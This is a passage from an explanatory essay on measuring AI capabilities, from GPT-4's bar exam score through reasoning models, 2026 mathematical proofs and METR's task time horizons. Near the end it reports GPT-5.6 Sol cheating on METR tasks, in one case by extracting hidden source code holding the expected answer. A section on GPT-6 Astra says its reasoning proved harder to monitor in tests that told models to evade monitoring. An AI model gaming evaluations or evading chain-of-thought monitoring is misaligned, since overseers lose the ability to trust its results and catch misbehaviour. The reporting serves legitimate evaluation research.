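| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its centre and width from published averages and pass rates. The average first-timer scores about 288, so GPT-4's 298 was only 10 points above average. (The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but according to its own conversion table that corresponds to a score of 300.)

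Martínez also tried to reproduce GPT-4's score and got nearly the same multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers correct compared with 75.7% originally. The essay score was less reliable because the graders, though lawyers, reported no training in marking this exam and compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. At first, they also knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

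GPT-4's percentile on the exam depended heavily on how much help the prompt gave it. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and instructions suited to the exam. Those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July test-takers.

In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), two of the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, stood by the 90th-percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point resolves the objection that the February group consisted largely of people who had already failed the exam, so Martínez's lower figures are more convincing as a comparison with typical candidates.

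GPT-4's result is still impressive after the correction. Its score was comfortably above 270, the most common pass mark. Martínez placed GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd, a very large improvement for one generation of models.

### Questions in the training data

A high score means less if the model has already seen the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for it, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each exam question and searched for them in GPT-4's pre-training text. It found none of the bar exam questions, but 39% of the LSAT questions and 73% of the AP US History questions. OpenAI then rescored each exam without the questions it had found and reported the lower of the two scores.

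GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 when the questions it had apparently seen in training were left out. It had answered 64% of those questions correctly, compared with 84% of the others. This suggests that seeing the questions beforehand hadn't helped it much, but the comparison is hard to interpret. As Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out, no human has ever taken an LSAT with 39% of the questions missing, and the missing questions may have been the hardest.

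Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the search wouldn't find a question whose names and numbers had changed. They also argued that bar exam questions resemble each other far more than they resemble legal work, so having read any of them could make a model look more useful than it is, even if none closely matched the test questions.

The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from programming, because contest websites date their problems. Little of GPT-4's training text was written after September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that it solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from throughout 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those published before 5 September but none of those published after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem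 had appeared, although it had no internet access.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjusted for how difficult people found the problem. If GPT-4 worked out its answers from scratch, a problem's popularity should have made no difference to the results. It did make a difference, but only for problems published before GPT-4's training text ended.

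OpenAI's own Codeforces result avoided this problem because it used recent contests, and GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile. For most of the other exams, nobody could separate old questions from new ones. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's results, though. The search found no bar exam questions in the training text. A separate study by Microsoft and OpenAI found that GPT-4 also did well on medical exam questions behind a paywall, which it is less likely to have seen.

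Sensitivity to wording can be another sign of memorisation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell altered details of a business school exam question in a way that wouldn't fool a person, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader of the AI Snake Oil article reported that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time they tried it.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

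Researchers at Microsoft had access to an early version of GPT-4 before its release and described their experiments with it in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) credits that paper with making explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence.

Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They thought standard benchmarks were a poor way to test GPT-4 for this capability, because the model might have seen them in training. They invented tasks instead, often by combining subjects that rarely occur together,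 and judged the answers themselves.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. This version of the model had learned only from text, yet its code produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. To test whether it had copied a drawing, the researchers deleted the code for the horn, altered the rest, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, so it must have identified which shape in the code was the head.

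Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to spread the laptop's weight, and putting the bottle and the nail on top. It also wrote a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

GPT-4's failures were mostly in planning. It answered 88 instead of 92 when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, but did much better on such sums when told to write out the intermediate steps. It also struggled to write a short poem whose last line reversed the word order of the first. Both lines have to make sense, so the writer must think of the last one before committing to the first. Bubeck and colleagues attributed these mistakes to the model's inability to go back and revise what it has written.

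"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of an AGI system. GPT-4 fell short of the paper's own definition of AGI because it planned badly and, according to OpenAI's report, did not learn from experience.

Critics objected that outsiders could not check the results, since the Microsoft team had used an unreleased model. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 the same month, which let others try the same prompts. But the company had trained the public version further, so a different answer from that model would not show that the original result was wrong.

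The choice of examples is a more serious problem, because readers could not tell how many prompts the team had tried or how often GPT-4 had failed. A few striking successes can show that a model is able to do something, but not how reliably. Bubeck and colleagues accepted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal and might not meet the usual standards of scientific testing.

The experiments also lacked controls. The team did not have full details of the training data, so they could not confirm that a task was new to the model. Altering the unicorn's code partly addressed this, because no web page is likely to contain that exact drawing with the horn missing. The team also described GPT-4's performance as strikingly close to human level without having a group of people do the same tasks under the same conditions.

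The paper is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 had broad abilities and could combine them in new ways, but weak evidence about how it compared with people. Any claim about AGI also requires that comparison.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that compares a machine directly with a person. A human interrogator exchanges text messages with both, and each tries to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

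In an easier version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a single partner, who may be a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran this version with five-minute conversations in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the full version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. If interrogators guessed at random, they would pick the AI system half the time.

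Jones and Bergen prompted every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

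| System | Students | Prolific participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The figures show how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human. With the persona, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person, which is more than passing requires. Without the persona, its results differed significantly from chance among the students but not among the Prolific participants.

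GPT-4.5 was much better at following a strategy for seeming human than at devising one. The basic prompt told the model its goal but gave it no persona, and with that prompt it usually lost. The credit for its success with a persona might therefore seem to belong to whoever wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That is a fair reply if the question is only whether GPT-4.5 can pass for human.

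The way interrogators made their choices also limits what the result can show about intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often based their verdicts on writing style or a gut feeling, and one of the most reliable signs of a human was not knowing something. The persona helped GPT-4.5 partly by making it leave out information it could have given. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, and intelligence is only one part of that.

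The Turing test result shows that GPT-4.5 can stand in for a stranger in a short online chat, which matters for fraud and for some jobs. Gullible interrogators alone don't explain the result, because they usually spotted ELIZA and GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. The test doesn't show that the model would fool an expert or keep up the pretence for an hour.

### Is there a general factor in models?

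In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explains the pattern. If something similar is true of models, a high score on one test is some evidence that a model will do well on others.

To measure how strong such a factor is, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of tests and then find the one weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variation in all the scores. In the simple case where all K tests have the same correlation r with each other, the total captures this share of the variation:

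share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 52%. Human test batteries typically give 40 to 60%.

The figures for models are higher. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a share of about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer also analyzed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, and found a share of 90%.

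Part of this reflects progress. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the sample mixes old models with new ones. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. Models also learn from much the same web text, so the factor could come from shared training data rather than a single ability. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the benchmarks mostly seemed to measure acquired knowledge.

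*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor later weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released over the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as models becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that the last figure rests on only four models, too few to confirm a change. Correlations also shrink when every model scores close to the maximum, which was happening on some of these tests.

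Krakauer offers further evidence of specialisation, but it is partly a statistical artefact. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. When all five tests contribute about equally to the general factor, as they did here, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The negative average therefore doesn't show that models trade one skill for another. The more informative finding is that two pairs of tests stayed positively correlated: advanced mathematics with science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

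A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark will probably beat them on others, which gives some support to using test scores as a sign of broader ability. However, this pattern only shows how models compare with each other, and it would look the same if every model were far below human level or far above it. It also doesn't show that good benchmark scores carry over to practical work, because the benchmarks are all tests with answers that are easy to mark.

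Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, had only a limited connection to users' preferences in blind comparisons and to performance on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Dhar and colleagues suggest that researchers measure generality directly, as a model's average performance over the whole range of tasks that matter, instead of looking for a hidden trait called intelligence.

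They add that an average is not enough, because two models can have the same average when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. GPT-4's results on the two mathematics contests are a small example of why the pattern of failures matters. The proposal avoids defining intelligence, but someone still has to choose the tasks and how much each counts, and that choice affects how general a model looks.

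## Models that reason before they answer

GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when the Microsoft team told it to write out the steps. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to write one for every question, and its successors up to GPT-6 Astra work the same way.

### Why written steps help

Chain-of-thought prompting came before any special training for reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the answer, but when the example showed the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

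A standard transformer passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. To answer the apple question directly, it has to do both calculations within those layers before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the steps, it only has to subtract first. The 3 then becomes part of the text, which the model can read through attention, and it only has to add 6. A harder problem can have more steps, and therefore more computation.

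Writing out the working helps a model only if it produces useful intermediate results before it answers. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the working, accuracy was about the same as with no working. It was also no better when the working came after the answer.

Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of the largest GPT-3 model in the study from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained little or nothing on problems that need only one step.

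Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had led Google's LaMDA to a wrong answer. Nearly half were correct except for one small mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

### How o1 learned to reason

Prompting makes a model imitate worked solutions, and people seldom write down their false starts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length and correct itself. It has published few details, but the general method is well known, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a comparable model, R1. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

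1. The model writes several attempts at a problem that has a known answer, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

In a simple version, the weight of each attempt is its score minus the average score for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

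InstructGPT's reward model estimated how much people would like an answer, so a pleasing answer could score well even if it was wrong. A program that compares a model's numerical answer with the correct one is much less likely to reward a wrong answer. But it checks only the result, so it also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about how language models work, gives an example of the resulting behaviour. A reasoning model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 may try 5 and 5, calculate that their product is 25, and go back to try 3 and 7.

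OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a contest with 15 questions per paper for strong American school students.

| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per question | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as chosen by a scoring program | 93% |

These are scores for the finished o1. The preview that users received in September 2024 scored about 45% with one attempt. OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily as it gave o1 more reinforcement learning and more time on each question. Developers could now improve results by using more computation when a model answers, as well as during pre-training.

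The next major reasoning model, o3, came out in April 2025. It could search the web and run code while reasoning. An earlier version had scored much higher than previous models on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

### GPT-5's router

Reasoning takes time and money, and many questions don't need it. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to choose from a menu of fast models and reasoning models, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered too complicated. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, how hard the question is, whether the answer needs tools, and whether the user explicitly asks the model to think harder. Developers who use the API can choose the reasoning model directly and set how much reasoning it does.

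The router broke down for part of launch day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even when the router works, two people who used GPT-5 may have had answers from different models, and a benchmark score for the reasoning model is a poor guide to the quality of the quick replies. In MIT Technology Review, Grace Huckins called o1 a major technological advance and GPT-5 above all a refined product. That seems a fair description of the router, which made reasoning available to people who had never opened the model menu but did not improve the reasoning itself.

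### Does GPT-6 Astra reuse its layers?

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model was a "looped transformer". A looped transformer sends the output of a stack of layers back through the same stack at least once. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers but stores the parameters of only 22.

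The idea of looping goes back to at least 2018. Like a chain of thought, looping lets a model do more computation before it answers, but the intermediate results are lists of numbers that nobody can read. In one experiment Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step mathematics.

The Information also reported that Astra's technique hides some or all of its chain of thought. That would be a safety problem, because OpenAI monitors the written reasoning for signs that a model is misbehaving.

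OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to what he called confused reporting by saying that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of operations that have to happen one after another to produce a token. Astra might reach that depth by running its layers twice, or it might have more layers. If he is right, the depth limits how much hidden work can go into each token in either case. Raschka thinks some form of looping is very likely, but expects that better training and data account for most of Astra's improvement.

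OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. The company says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and solves problems in fewer written steps. Looping could help reduce the number of steps, but so could any increase in ability. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, needs about 80% more tokens to reach similar results, and few people would conclude that Sol is hiding something. He also explains that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written reasoning.

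### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple questioned whether reasoning models had learned to reason in any general way. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models might have seen the questions in training. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. They therefore turned to four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, including these two:

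- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles, using a simulator to check every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero. Near that point, reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the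 models the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was written largely with the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had scored the models as failing at impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and answered that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

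That defence looks weaker after *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of the puzzle. Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. More pairs did not always make the puzzle harder. Gemini took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

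Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. His figures don't support this well. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but models were failing at around eight, which takes some 2,550 tokens. He suggested that the models were deliberately stopping early, and quoted output in which one described doing so. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to keep an answer short doesn't explain a wrong move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

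Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right. This result, from only a few trials, suggests that the models had learned the method. But the program is a standard exercise that was probably in their training data, and writing it doesn't test whether they can carry out the method themselves.

A small chance of error on each move can make a model's accuracy collapse, even if its method for solving the puzzle is correct. If the model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all 2ⁿ − 1 moves right with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

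| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This is the reverse of the effect that made GPT-3's arithmetic seem to improve suddenly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for long, simple tasks, and concluded that the failures were mistakes in execution. But the error rate rose as a task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes were in the context. Reasoning reduced this effect.

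Some of Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the same procedure solves both.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They took this as a sign of pattern matching, because a model with genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, in their view. But their paper also contains the formula behind the table above, which gives a sharp drop for any model that makes occasional mistakes, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

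Apple's experiments support a narrower claim, that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures without running code, and that they generated less reasoning just when the problems required more. Letting them write and run a program would solve these particular puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this would be like letting a student use software in an integration exam. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to test unaided reasoning, but it matters less to someone who just wants the puzzle solved.

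### The mathematics of 2026

One wrong step can also invalidate a long proof. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points on a flat surface. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about this question.

A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. With a spacing of 1/5, you can also travel a distance of exactly 1 by going three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners instead of 4, which makes about 6n pairs. By choosing finer grids for larger sets of points, Erdős reached

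n^(1 + C / log log n) pairs,

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. The model proved that it isn't. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that contain many more steps of length exactly 1. A published extract from its chain of thought includes the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look."

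OpenAI described the unreleased model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search for proofs. Nine mathematicians checked the result and wrote a simpler version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, explain that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. They trace the key ideas to earlier work in number theory and find one part of the argument needlessly complicated. But letting the number systems grow without limit was new, and most experts had probably believed the conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the result the first AI proof that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if people had produced it without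 AI.

Others have since translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and takes two earlier theorems as given. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the assumptions are sound and that the formal statement matches the original problem. The researchers compared the two assumed theorems with the published sources by hand.

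In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented more results from an internal version of Astra, which was then unreleased. The model found all ten solutions using about $2,000 worth of tokens, then wrote a Lean proof of each.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a group of agents running on a next-generation model found the proof. Scientific American reported that the proof checker Lean had certified it, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning about a method he and a colleague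 were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The certification doesn't establish who deserves credit or how much of the idea came from the model.

These proofs are hard to reconcile with a general barrier to reasoning like the one Apple suggested, although the models are newer and finding a proof is different from carrying out hundreds of routine moves. Part of the models' strength may be persistence. After GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solved a 50-year-old problem, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who had checked the unit distance proof, suggested that people might have missed the solution because they would try the natural approach, see it fail and give up, while the AI kept trying small variations, The Decoder reports. He also criticised the lack of citations to earlier work.

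### Beyond checkable answers

Trying many variations helps a model only if it can check whether one has worked. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such checks, but even there they may require a person. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

OpenAI's figures comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on different kinds of work give one indication of how far the skill extends.

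| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The gains in mathematics and scientific computing are far larger than the others. The tests differ in difficulty, so their point gains aren't directly comparable, but the last four scores are low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Astra's records in biology and medicine are therefore weaker evidence against Marcus's doubts than they first appear. The large gain in scientific computing suggests that the subject matters less than whether a program can test the result.

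A physics result from February fits this too. GPT-5.2, a released model, proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this interaction not to occur. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal model then proved the formula and the paper's authors verified it. Although the discovery was in physics, it could be checked mathematically, whereas a proposal for a new drug can take years to test.

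Developers can extend the method by finding more tasks whose results software can check. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for this purpose. The model gets a task such as changing something in an application, sees screenshots, chooses where to click and what to type, and is rewarded if it succeeds. No such test exists for an essay or a business plan, so developers have to rely on the judgement of people or other models, and training can then reward answers that merely please the judge.

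## Models that carry out long tasks

Training a model on tasks where it clicks and types in software prepares it to work as an agent. A chatbot that answers once returns text and leaves the next step to the user. An agent can open a file, run a program or press a button, and it sees the result before choosing its next action.

The same model can do both. The difference is the harness, the program around the model that carries out the actions and puts the results into the context window.

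### How an agent fills in a tax return

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed the model filling in a Form 1040, the main income tax return for individuals in the United States. The steps below show how an agent would typically do this for an invented taxpayer with $52,000 in wages and $310 in bank interest.

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, a screenshot and a list of possible actions, such as clicking, typing and opening files.
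2. The model chooses to open the wage statement. The harness opens it and returns a new screenshot, where the model reads "$52,000".
3. The model clicks on the box for wages and types the number. It then does the same for the interest.
4. The model looks at the form again. Total income should be $52,310, but the form shows $52,620, so the interest has gone in twice.
5. The model deletes the duplicate, checks the total and moves on to the next part of the form. At the end, it asks the user to review the return.

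Every action is still a prediction of the next tokens. The model writes a command, and the harness carries it out.

Checking the result gives an agent a chance to catch its own mistakes. But if the model misreads the wage statement and doesn't catch the error, every later total will be wrong too.

A long job can also fill the context window. Harnesses have usually had the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, but each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones.

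### From Operator to Astra

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms or order groceries in a web browser. The Codex agent, released that spring, could edit a company's code and run tests on it. In July, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a command line, so one agent could look something up, analyse it and put the results in a spreadsheet.

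Astra extends this to ordinary desktop software. To use a program through its screen, a model has to find the right button, which is hard in crowded professional applications. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of this skill, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

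1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

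The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the 80% horizon from the same curve.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

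According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which is nearly a fourfold increase each year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

Progress has since been faster than many people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

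In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports on results that METR published in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

### How precise are the horizons?

In a November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. One reason is that models sometimes cheat on the tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

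| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it gave no 80% horizon for Sol. The usual rule makes sense for judging whether a user would get acceptable work, but it may underestimate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

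The tasks METR used for Sol also included few long ones. Only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. It warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected every task equally, it would shift all the models' horizons together and not change the doubling time. The reanalysis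 could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

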